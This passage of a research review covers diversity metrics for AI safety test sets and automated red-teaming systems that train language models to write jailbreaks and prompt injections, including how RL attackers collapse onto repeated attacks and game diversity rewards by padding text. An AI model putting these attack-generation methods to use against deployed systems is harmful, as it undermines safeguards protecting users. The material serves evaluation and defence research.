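The Vendi score was designed to avoid the ceiling on average distance. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where a forest with a hundred species may be less diverse than it sounds if nearly all the trees belong to one of them. Ecologists therefore calculate an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. The Vendi score does the same for any collection of items whose similarity can be measured:

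1. Make a table *K* of the similarity between every input and every other, with 1 for an input compared with itself.
2. Divide every entry by the number of inputs, *n*.
3. Find the eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ of the resulting matrix. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation.
4. Calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues and take its exponential:

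Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

Ten equal groups of identical inputs give ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and 90 of zero. Their entropy is −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1, which equals ln 10, and the exponential of that is 10. Similarly, two groups give 2 and fifty give 50. A score of *v* means that a set is as diverse as *v* completely dissimilar inputs, an interpretation that *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) gives for biological samples. The lopsided set scores only 1.65, because nine single inputs add little diversity to 91 identical ones.

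The Vendi score also detects when two features of the inputs always vary together. Suppose half of a test set is English questions about medicines and the other half is Polish questions about money, while a second set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of these languages and topics. Two inputs count as identical if they share both features, half similar if they share one, and unrelated if they share neither. With 100 inputs, the average distance is 0.51 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.8 for the second. This difference is useful because if a model fails only on the Polish questions in the first set, the tester can't tell whether the language or the topic caused it.

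An effective number of kinds differs from the effective sample size, which also depends on how similarly the model behaves on related inputs. Fifty dissimilar inputs may provide fewer than fifty independent pieces of evidence about a model.

#### Dependence on the embedding model

The score also depends on the similarity values, and embedding models rarely give unrelated texts a similarity of exactly zero. If a model gives every pair of unrelated inputs in the artificial example a similarity of 0.3, the Vendi scores for the three equal sets fall from 2, 10 and 50 to about 1.9, 7.7 and 27, even though the inputs are the same. Someone who reads 27 as the number of kinds will undercount them by nearly half. Scores from different embedding models are therefore not comparable.

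Su and colleagues found that the choice of embedding model can also change which measures work well. With one model, the average distance was weak at detecting both variety and balance. With a second it was reasonable at both, and with a third it was strong on balance but weak on variety. When they used a model trained to represent writing style, no measure could detect differences in subject matter, as would be expected. A tester therefore has to choose an embedding model that represents the features that matter for the test. Their experiments used single English sentences from an encyclopaedia, so the rankings may not hold for long conversations or attacks.

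Embeddings of meaning can also miss the differences a red teamer cares about. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* warns that attacks with diverse embeddings do not necessarily differ in attack style or type of risk. Two requests for the same harmful information may have very different embeddings because one mentions a pharmacist and the other a pirate.

### Entropy and coverage

Other measures start from labels instead of text. If someone has sorted the inputs into kinds, and *p*ᵢ is the share of inputs in kind *i*, the entropy of the set is:

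*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. It is 0 when all the inputs are of one kind and highest when they are spread evenly across the kinds. Two equal groups have an entropy of 1 bit, and fifty equal groups have about 5.6 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits (or taking the exponential, if the logarithms are natural) gives an effective number of kinds. This number equals the Vendi score if inputs with the same label are treated as identical and inputs with different labels as unrelated.

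Entropy does not account for disparity, so two brands of painkiller count as being as different from each other as painkillers and firearms. Some testers also divide entropy by its maximum to get a figure between 0 and 1. If the maximum is calculated from the groups present, all three evenly divided sets in the artificial example score 1, because the adjusted figure measures only balance and not the number of kinds.

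Coverage is the share of the listed kinds that a test includes, and it ignores balance. On a list of 50 kinds, the lopsided set and the set with ten equal groups both have 20% coverage. A kind counts as covered even if the test has only one input of that kind, which is very weak evidence about it. Testers can fix this by requiring a minimum number of inputs before they count a kind as covered.

The greater difficulty is that a test's coverage can be complete or poor depending on whose taxonomy the tester uses. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) describes six safety benchmarks whose taxonomies vary widely in detail. SimpleSafetyTests has five areas of harm, SafetyBench has seven categories, and AIR-Bench 2024 has 314. The 100 items in SimpleSafetyTests cover all five of its own areas, but if each item belonged to one AIR-Bench category,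 they could cover at most 32% of that taxonomy.

A list with more categories isn't automatically better, because it may divide one subject into forty categories and another into two. A list also can't be used to measure variation in anything it omits, such as the answer format in the conditional misalignment experiments.

#### Coverage of failures

Coverage can also mean the share of kinds in which a test has found failures. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, use this second meaning for an automated red-teaming system. Their list is a set of 14 safety policies, each describing a class of harmful content, which they can combine with a list of languages. They define coverage as:

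coverage = (1/*PL*) × Σ Σ [*x*ₚ,ₗ > *N*]

*P* is the number of policies, *L* is the number of languages, and *x*ₚ,ₗ is the number of different successful attacks on policy *p* in language *l*. The bracket equals 1 if that number exceeds the threshold *N* and 0 otherwise. The attacker gets 10,000 attempts and the threshold is 1,000, so a policy counts as covered if more than a tenth of the attempts succeed. To keep trivial variations from inflating the count, a new success counts only if it shares less than a third of its word pairs with every earlier one. The researchers chose this limit after inspecting examples.

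A low figure on this measure is hard to interpret because, as Hu and colleagues point out, higher coverage may mean a better attacker or a less safe model. The threshold also removes a lot of information, since a policy with 900 successful attacks counts the same as a policy with none. Testers who report coverage should therefore state whether they are counting the kinds tried or the kinds in which the model failed, and how many inputs or failures a kind needs to be counted.

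### Distinct topics and distinct failures

A tester without a suitable list of the kinds of input can use a computer to find them. The usual method is to embed the inputs, group nearby embeddings into clusters and count the clusters. Hu and colleagues do this with a sample of 1,000 successful attacks for each policy, and use the average number of clusters as the number of distinct topics.

Their results show why it is useful to count topics separately. They first had a general-purpose language model write attacks in English, with no special training. On average, 21.1% of its attacks succeeded, it covered nine of the 14 policies, and its successful attacks had about 196 topics per policy. After they trained it on examples of successful and unsuccessful attacks, its success rate rose to 56.2% and its coverage rose to 13 policies, but the number of topics per policy fell to about 182. The success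 rate and coverage alone would not have shown that its attacks had become slightly more repetitive within policies.

Clustering also involves arbitrary choices. The same 1,000 attacks can form twenty clusters or two hundred, depending on how similar two attacks must be to count as one topic. Cluster counts are therefore useful for comparing test sets clustered in the same way, but not for determining how many topics a set really contains.

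The number of items also affects cluster counts, since a larger collection of failures will usually form more clusters even when the underlying variety is the same. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), a system that searches for models' errors and clusters them, models with higher error rates also had more clusters of errors, with a correlation of 0.864. The researchers took this as evidence that cluster counts are a meaningful sign of diverse failures. That may be right, but the correlation could also come from the larger number of failures. Sampling an equal number of failures from each model, as Hu and colleagues do where enough are available, makes the comparison fairer.

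### Does a higher score go with more failures found?

A mathematically sound measure of diversity is still useless for testing if sets that score higher don't reveal more failures. Researchers studied this relationship in image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures, before large language models were in wide use, but their first conclusion was misleading.

#### Neuron coverage

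A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which produces a number in response to an input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates beyond a chosen threshold. The idea came from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code. In the DeepXplore experiments, a small number of inputs ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 34% of the neurons.

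A test set can achieve high neuron coverage without being thorough. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) recounts a demonstration in which 25 randomly chosen, slightly altered images of handwritten digits achieved complete coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that generating test images to increase coverage was less effective at finding defects than generating them with gradients, which are calculations of how to change an image to push the classifier towards an error.

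#### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, proposed measuring the images instead of the neurons. They used a separate network to convert each image into a list of features, much like an embedding, and calculated the geometric diversity of a set as a determinant:

*G*(*S*) = det(*V* × *V*ᵀ)

Each row of *V* contains the features of one image. The determinant is the square of the volume of the shape that the rows span, so images whose rows point in very different directions give a large value.

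The researchers drew many test sets of equal size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and counted the faults each revealed. Many misclassified images fail for the same reason, so the researchers clustered the errors and counted each cluster as one fault. The rank correlation between geometric diversity and faults was typically about 0.25 to 0.39. The correlation for neuron coverage was inconsistent, ranging from about −0.2 to 0.3, and rarely statistically significant. Geometric diversity was clearly the better predictor, but still a modest one. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in ranking, so many of the more diverse sets revealed fewer faults than less diverse ones.

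The determinant used to measure geometric diversity is zero if a set contains any duplicates, so all three equal sets in the artificial example would score 0. Without the duplicates, they would all score 1, whether two inputs remained or fifty. The measure therefore works only for comparing sets of the same size.

Neuron coverage has had little influence on tests of language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes its use on these models as largely unexplored. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside testers seldom have.

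#### Coverage and diversity are different properties

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a proper measure of coverage must never fall when a tester adds a test, because the new test can't undo what the earlier ones achieved. They criticise a recent measure based on how widely a neuron's outputs vary, because extra tests can lower it. If two inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

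Average distance, entropy and the Vendi score also behave this way. Suppose a tester has ten groups of ten inputs and adds 900 more inputs to one of the groups. The Vendi score falls from 10 to 1.65, but the enlarged set still contains all the original inputs, so it will reveal at least as many failures if the model's behaviour is consistent. A developer could also raise the score by deleting inputs. A diversity score is therefore best suited to comparing test sets of the same size, and a tester should report it alongside the set's size and coverage.

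#### Evidence from language models

On their 46 prompt templates, Yoon and colleagues compared compression distance with two other measures, one based on embeddings and the other on short runs of characters or words. Neither of these two was significantly better than random order over the templates as a whole.

But the best distance depended on the task. One task was to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket had a partner. On the researchers' 0-to-100 scale for how early failures appeared, the compression distance scored 71.3 and the embedding distance 51.6, against 49.8 for random order. A string of brackets has hardly any meaning for an embedding to represent. On a task that involved sorting descriptions into categories, such as companies and buildings, the embedding distance scored 66.6 and the compression distance 51.9, against 50.1 for random order. Yoon and colleagues suggest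 that testers might one day predict the best distance from the task. For now, a safety tester who doesn't yet know what makes a model fail has no reliable way to choose a distance, which is a reason to try more than one.

Whether diversity helps also depends on what the tester counts. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) ran more than a million tests on five systems, covering harmful requests to chatbots, in-car navigation and control of car functions such as heating and windows. Their program combined features of inputs that had come close to causing failures to make new ones. One version looked only for failures. Another also favored inputs that were far from the failures it had already found, and regularly replaced some of the inputs that hadn't caused failures.

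In all three areas, the version that rewarded distance found fewer failures but more types of failure. Both versions found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly every configuration. The trade-off makes sense because a program that has found a weak spot can easily produce more failures by staying there. A new type of failure is usually more useful to a developer who wants to repair a model than another example of a familiar one.

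In part of their study, Yoon and colleagues did the opposite and measured distance only from inputs the model had passed, so that the search could return to areas where the model had failed. This made the compression distance better at finding failures in 32 of the 46 tasks, although the average gain was under 1%. They accepted that some of the extra failures would be similar, because seeing several like them can help a developer recognise a pattern.

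### Redundancy in existing benchmarks

All the measures so far describe the inputs. Another approach uses test results to check whether two items reveal different things about the models. Two questions may look unrelated even though exactly the same models pass both and the rest fail both. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that items that look diverse in their text or embeddings may still test similar abilities.

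Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, provides a way to analyse this. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question two properties: its difficulty, and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. In a safety test, the test-takers are models and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

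Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of passing is one half. A computer estimates all three from a large table of which models passed which items.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They calculated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the differences between models. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", but caution that these names only summarise which benchmarks go together.

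Some of the benchmarks were close to duplicates. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model can raise its scores on the first two by refusing more requests of every kind, but its score on OR-Bench-Hard will then tend to fall. Averaging the three scores would count refusal twice and obscure that drop.

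There was also redundancy within benchmarks. When a program chose each item based on a model's previous responses, about ten items were enough to estimate the model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard. These estimates had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random items, and they ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks did. With 50 items, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Much of the reduction in test length was therefore possible because the benchmarks contained many items that gave similar information.

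Spagliardi and colleagues found much the same in six benchmarks, only one of which the other study also covered. For AIR-Bench 2024, they closely reproduced the ranking of models with 99.9% fewer responses, or about six of its 5,694 items per model.

#### Why redundancy doesn't make a test complete

These results show that developers could drop many existing items and still get about the same scores, but not that the existing items cover everything that matters. The analysis is based on models' responses to the benchmarks, so it leaves out any kind of input that no benchmark contains. If none of the eight benchmarks included long conversations, for example, the researchers would have found the same three factors no matter how the models behaved in long conversations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly note that a shorter test's ability to reproduce the full benchmark doesn't show that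 the benchmark predicts safety in actual use.

The method is also designed to find differences between models rather than failures. Before the analysis, the researchers removed items on which every model had the same result, since those items can't help rank the models. This step would also remove a harmful request that every model obeyed, which would be among the most important findings of a safety test.

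A program that selects the most informative test items will tend to skip those that reveal rare failures. The information an item provides about a model's ability is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *a* is how sharply the item discriminates between models of different ability and *P* is the model's chance of passing it. This is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. If two items discriminate equally sharply, one that the model passes half the time provides about 250 times as much information as one it passes 999 times in 1,000.

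In AIR-Bench, six items may be enough to rank models, but if each item belongs to one category, they cover at most six of the benchmark's 314 risk categories. A developer who wants to know which categories a model handles badly still has to test them all. The shorter tests do save money, which the developer can use to look for weaknesses with kinds of input that existing benchmarks lack.

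## Why do automated attackers repeat themselves, and what makes them vary?

Testers often train a language model to attack other models, rewarding it each time an attack succeeds. Such an attacker tends to write ever more similar attacks, which researchers call mode collapse. One attack that works earns the full reward, and training then makes the attacker more likely to write it again. Researchers have tried several remedies, including rewarding new attacks, using a search that keeps the best attack of each kind, and training against many models at once. These can make attacks more varied, but they often lower the success rate.

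### How a reward for success leads to repetition

The problem appeared in early work on automated red teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions that might provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. At first they asked the model for questions without training it or showing it examples. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. After one run, 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the model had settled on a single hypothetical scenario that drew offensive replies.

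Perez and colleagues also tried gentler methods. Showing the model some of its earlier successes as examples made its questions more effective with little loss of variety. Training it to imitate those successes worked about as well but reduced variety. No method was best at both provoking offensive replies and varying the questions.

Most versions of the training repeat the same four steps:

1. The attacker writes a batch of attacks.
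2. A judge gives each attack a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The program makes attacks with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
4. The adjusted attacker writes the next batch, which contains more of whatever worked in the last one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of this training, decides how strongly to adjust the attacker by calculating an "advantage" for each attack:

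*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the batch) / standard deviation of rewards in the batch

If one attack in a batch of 16 succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4. If eight succeed, each successful attack has an advantage of 1. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from the batch.

Suppose an attacker knows two attacks that always work. It writes attack A 10% of the time and attack B 1% of the time, and everything else it writes fails. B is just as good as A, but a batch of 16 has an 81% chance of containing A and only a 15% chance of containing B. Training therefore strengthens A more often, which makes A still more common in later batches. If the program adjusts a separate weight for each option, the simplest form of the mathematics gives these ratios:

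| Share of attacks that succeed | Uses of A for each use of B |
|---|---|
| 11% (before training) | 10 |
| 50% | 26 |
| 90% | 77 |
| 99% | 254 |

By the end of training, nearly every batch contains only successes, so the attacker learns almost nothing more that could bring B back. An attacker that used A and B equally would have earned the same reward, so the repetition comes from how training reaches a high score.

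Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the untrained model. In theory, the best attacker under this penalty would keep A and B at their original ratio of ten to one. But developers tend to keep the penalty small so that it doesn't hold back learning, which means it corrects the balance only weakly. In a real language model, the options also aren't separate. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that each update also makes similar texts more likely and suppresses alternatives that have done less well so far.

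### Measuring the loss of variety during training

Many developers train the attacker and the defending model together, so that each has to respond to the other's improvements. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that training both models with GRPO still tended to make the attacks less diverse, even though the defender should learn to resist a repeated attack. Two recent techniques meant to counter this side effect of GRPO didn't solve the problem.

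Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the result and measured diversity after every update to the attacker. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and the defender was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, and each round had two updates to the attacker followed by one to the defender. The attacker was rewarded only for success.

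After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it hadn't trained on. Tava converted the attacks to embeddings and calculated Attack Diversity Retention:

ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*ᵦ(*u*) / Σ *d*ᵦ(0)

Here *d*ᵦ(*u*) is the average distance between the attacks on request *b* after *u* updates, and *d*ᵦ(0) is that average before training. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. Because the measure compares only attacks on the same request, differences between requests can't hide repetition.

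Before training began, Tava decided to count a run as having lost diversity only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacks were still effective. All three runs met this criterion at round 12, and none had met it at either earlier check.

| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | Success on first attempt, before training and at round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
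| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0%, 77% |

Diversity rose early in both runs before falling, reaching 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and 1.66 after the second in run 2. Someone who stopped either run at that point would have concluded that training makes attacks more varied. The untrained attacker may have tended to write attacks in a similar way, and the first rewards may have disrupted that tendency before it settled on a successful pattern.

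The techniques also changed. In the first three updates, 53% of successful attacks asked for the harmful material in another format, such as a summary or a translation, and 14% presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In the last three updates, those shares were 16% and 63%. Runs 1 and 3 ended with nearly the same ADR but very different mixtures of techniques. At the last update, the most common technique accounted for 79% of successes in run 1 and 32% in run 3. ADR measures how similar the texts are, so it can't replace a count of techniques.

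Length explains part of the decline. Attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the runs, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and all three confidence intervals extended to 0.75 or above. Some of the lost variety may also have been among useless attacks, since nearly all of the untrained attacker's first attempts failed.

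The experiment has other limits. It used only 26 requests, one of which had too few valid attacks for the comparison. Tava decided to end training after seeing measurements from update 22, partly because of the budget. The stopping point matters because the values fluctuated. In run 1, ADR recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. The experiment also had no comparison group with a different reward or a frozen defender, so it shows that diversity fell during this kind of training but not which part of the training caused it.

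### Rewards for novelty

The most direct remedy is to pay the attacker for new attacks as well as successful ones. In curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, the program keeps every attack the attacker has written and scores each new one roughly like this:

reward = success + randomness of the attacker's output − shared wording with past attacks − similarity in meaning to past attacks

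The developer chooses a weight for each term. In the example with two attacks, each use of A lowers the reward for using A again, until B's reward is higher.

The way distance is measured also affects how much an attacker varies. *DiveR-CT* (2024) criticises rewards based on average similarity to all past attacks, because each past attack affects the average less as the collection grows. If an attacker has written 1,000 completely dissimilar attacks, an exact copy of one of them is still at an average distance of 0.999 from the collection, out of a maximum of 1. *DiveR-CT* instead uses the distance to the nearest past attacks, much as adaptive random testing does. It also requires the attacker to reach only a set level of success, which leaves more of the training for improving variety.

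One harsher method in *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model*, from Korea University, gives no reward for an attack the attacker has already found. Another trains two attackers side by side and rewards them for behaving differently from each other.

All these rewards depend on a measure of difference, and an attacker can raise its score without finding a new approach. Damianakis and Psounis cite an earlier study in which attackers earned diversity rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the beginning, although a human reader would have called these the same attack.

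### Keeping the best attack of each kind

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids a single contest among all attacks. It divides them into a grid, for instance with types of harm as rows and styles of attack as columns, and looks for the best attack in each cell. Ten types of harm and ten styles would make 100 cells. The method doesn't need to train the attacker. It repeats these steps:

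1. Choose an attack from the grid and a cell to aim for.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit that cell's type of harm and style.
3. Discard the result if it is almost the same as the original.
4. Run the new attack on the target model.
5. Put it in the cell if the cell is empty, or if a judge finds that it worked better than the attack already there.

In the grid, even a highly successful attack can replace only the attack in its own cell, so two attacks in different cells can both survive. The grid also makes gaps easy to see. Damianakis and Psounis describe it as the precedent in jailbreak research for their coverage measure, which counts the techniques that succeed at least once.

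But someone has to choose the grid's rows and columns. If A and B fall in the same cell, the search discards one of them. Nothing in the search encourages variation in features the grid leaves out, such as language or conversation length.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Another approach changes the aim of the training. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

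*P*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) / *Z*

*R*(*x*) is the reward for attack *x*, and *Z* is the total reward of all possible attacks. If A and B each have a reward of 1, a third attack has a reward of 0.5 and everything else has almost none, the attacker should produce these three about 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. A was ten times as common as B before training, but that no longer affects how often the attacker should produce each one.

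Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so the program has to estimate *Z* while it trains the attacker. One common method tries to make the following quantity as small as possible for every attack it samples:

(log *Z* + log *P*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

The quantity is zero when the attacker writes *x* exactly as often as it should. If A already makes up 90% of the attacks, this training makes A less likely even though A still works every time, which a reward for success alone would not do.

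Failed attacks need a small positive reward, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The developer has to set this reward very low, since there are far more ways to fail than to succeed and the small rewards add up.

The formula also balances individual texts rather than kinds of attack. If A has 1,000 wordings that all work and B has ten, a perfectly trained GFlowNet will write some version of A about 99% of the time. A tester who wants balance between kinds has to build that into the reward. According to Damianakis and Psounis, researchers using GFlowNets for jailbreaks have measured diversity by distances between words or embeddings. Those measures would count many of A's wordings as different.

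### Separating the goal from the method

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) observe that an untrained language model is good at thinking of varied things to attempt but bad at making them succeed. They therefore divide the job in two. First they generate a large collection of goals, either by asking a language model for them or by converting existing human-written attacks. Each goal has its own test of success. For example, if the goal of a harmless prompt injection is to make the model recommend daily exercise, a judge checks whether the response does so.

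They then train an attacker to achieve the goals. It makes several successive attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. The first attempt gets a higher reward if it resembles a simple example written for that goal, which discourages the attacker from using the same text for every goal. Later attempts get a higher reward if they differ from the most similar earlier attempt.

An ordinary distance works badly for these later attempts. They all pursue the same goal, so their embeddings are similar even when the methods differ. The researchers therefore remove the part of the embedding associated with goals:

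*φ*_style(*x*) = *φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*)*P*

Here *φ*(*x*) is the embedding of attack *x*, and *P* is a matrix that picks out the directions of the goal embeddings. Suppose two attacks have the embeddings (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44), where the first number represents the goal and the other two represent style. Their ordinary cosine distance is only about 0.19, but it rises to 1 when the first number is removed.

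Finally, the researchers multiply the rewards for success, similarity to the example, novelty relative to earlier attempts, and brevity. If they added success and novelty instead, a perfect attack repeated word for word could still earn half the maximum reward. With multiplication, it earns nothing if its novelty is zero. The reward for brevity discourages the attacker from padding its attacks with arbitrary text, which the researchers found was an easy way to raise the diversity score.

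They tested the method against GPT-4 Turbo, using attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. Each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 jailbreak goals it had not seen in training. The table gives averages over three trained versions of each attacker, except the untrained one. Diversity is the average cosine distance between attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
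| Untrained, given one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempt in training | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, ordinary distance | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, distance without the goal | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method, in the last row, had a success rate 17 percentage points lower than training on success alone, but its attacks were seven times as diverse. Most of the gain in overall diversity came from setting separate goals and making several attempts. Removing the goal from the distance made the attacks more diverse in style, as intended, but not more diverse overall.

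The success rate of attackers trained with the curiosity reward had a standard deviation of 0.42, so some worked very well and others hardly at all. Beutel and colleagues read the attacks and found the curiosity-driven ones "fairly uniform to the human eye", even though their diversity score was four times that of the attacker trained on success alone.

The full method has a larger weakness. The success rates in the table come from an automated filter that looks for any harmful content. When the researchers checked whether responses met the assigned goal, the attackers trained on several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. They had largely learned to provoke whatever harmful content the filter would recognise, so the varied list of goals produced less variety of harm than its length suggests. In the prompt injection tests, where meeting the assigned goal was the only measure of success,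 the full method succeeded 35% of the time.

### Training against many defenders

OpenAI later trained a much larger attacker, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*. It learned mainly to write prompt injections, and its training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red can try an attack on the defender, read the response and revise the attack before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if that version succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

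In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often narrowed to one class of strategies. To counter this, the researchers trained the attacker against many defenders, especially ones resistant to different types of attack. An attack that works on only one defender gets no reward against the others, so the attacker has to find each defender's weaknesses. Tava's experiment lacked this pressure because it used only one defender at a time, although that defender kept changing. Using many defenders would help little if a single attack worked on all of them.

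Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt its approach to the target. But the researchers don't report how diverse the attacks were when it trained against one defender compared with many. They base their statement that the final GPT-Red writes diverse attacks on reading the attacks.

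OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the results show how much a measured success rate depends on the attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a fixed set that people had written for a public competition in 2025, though the automated grader wrongly counted one response as a successful attack. GPT-Red still succeeded in somewhat under 4% of attempts when it wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario. On several harder collections that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Those collections included some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and tasks from unfamiliar settings.

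Even the figure of nearly 4% may understate GPT-5.6's vulnerability, because the model had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. An equally capable attacker that favours different kinds of attacks might succeed more often. The developer needs variety among attackers as well as within each attacker's output.

### Does a broad search find more weaknesses?

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tests a red-teaming system that counts distinct vulnerabilities as well as successful attacks. Two parts of the system propose tests. The "explore" part looks for untried consequences and routes into the target, while the "exploit" part repairs attacks that nearly worked and varies those that succeeded. To compare them directly, the researchers ran each part alone and then both together on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks such as banking and booking travel.

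| Search | Attack success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Refining promising attacks had a slightly higher success rate than exploring, but exploring found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. When working alone, the refining part could use only the candidates from the system's initial survey of the target, which helps explain why it found so few. The combined search did best on both measures, but it may have had more attempts, because each part could propose up to eight tests per round.

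Attacks that vary in one respect don't necessarily vary in another. He, Mitra and colleagues also ran ASPIRE with different language models writing the attacks. The successful attacks by Gemini 3.7 Flash and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were about equally varied in method, with entropies of 0.775 and 0.768 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Flash-Lite's were less varied in their consequences, with an entropy of 0.593 compared with 0.903 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

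Damianakis and Psounis's system, AUTOPI, searches broadly by following a taxonomy of 34 prompt injection techniques with 132 subdivisions. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's aim. AUTOPI first tries one standard attack, then writes an attack for each subdivision and reworks it up to three times if it fails. It stops at the first success or after 529 attempts per scenario. The researchers compared it with three other recent attackers on AgentDojo, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

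AUTOPI's successful attacks used 31 of the 34 techniques (91%), while no other attacker's used more than 22 (65%). Climbing the Hill, the most effective of the other attackers, succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AUTOPI but relied heavily on a few techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

AUTOPI has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers measured coverage with the same taxonomy that guides its search. They therefore labelled every attack from its text alone, ignoring the technique the attacker intended. They also compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 from each attacker, AUTOPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and the next best covered 20.4, so much of the original gap disappeared. When they measured variety with embeddings instead of the taxonomy, another attacker matched AUTOPI on one embedding model and beat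 it on a second. AUTOPI led on both models only when the researchers left out the scenarios the standard attack could already break.

AUTOPI's lead was also small on a more resistant target. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, and the next two attackers each succeeded in five. AUTOPI covered nine techniques, and the best of the other attackers covered seven. There were too few successes to tell reliably which attacker covers more techniques.

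### Do varied attacks make better training material?

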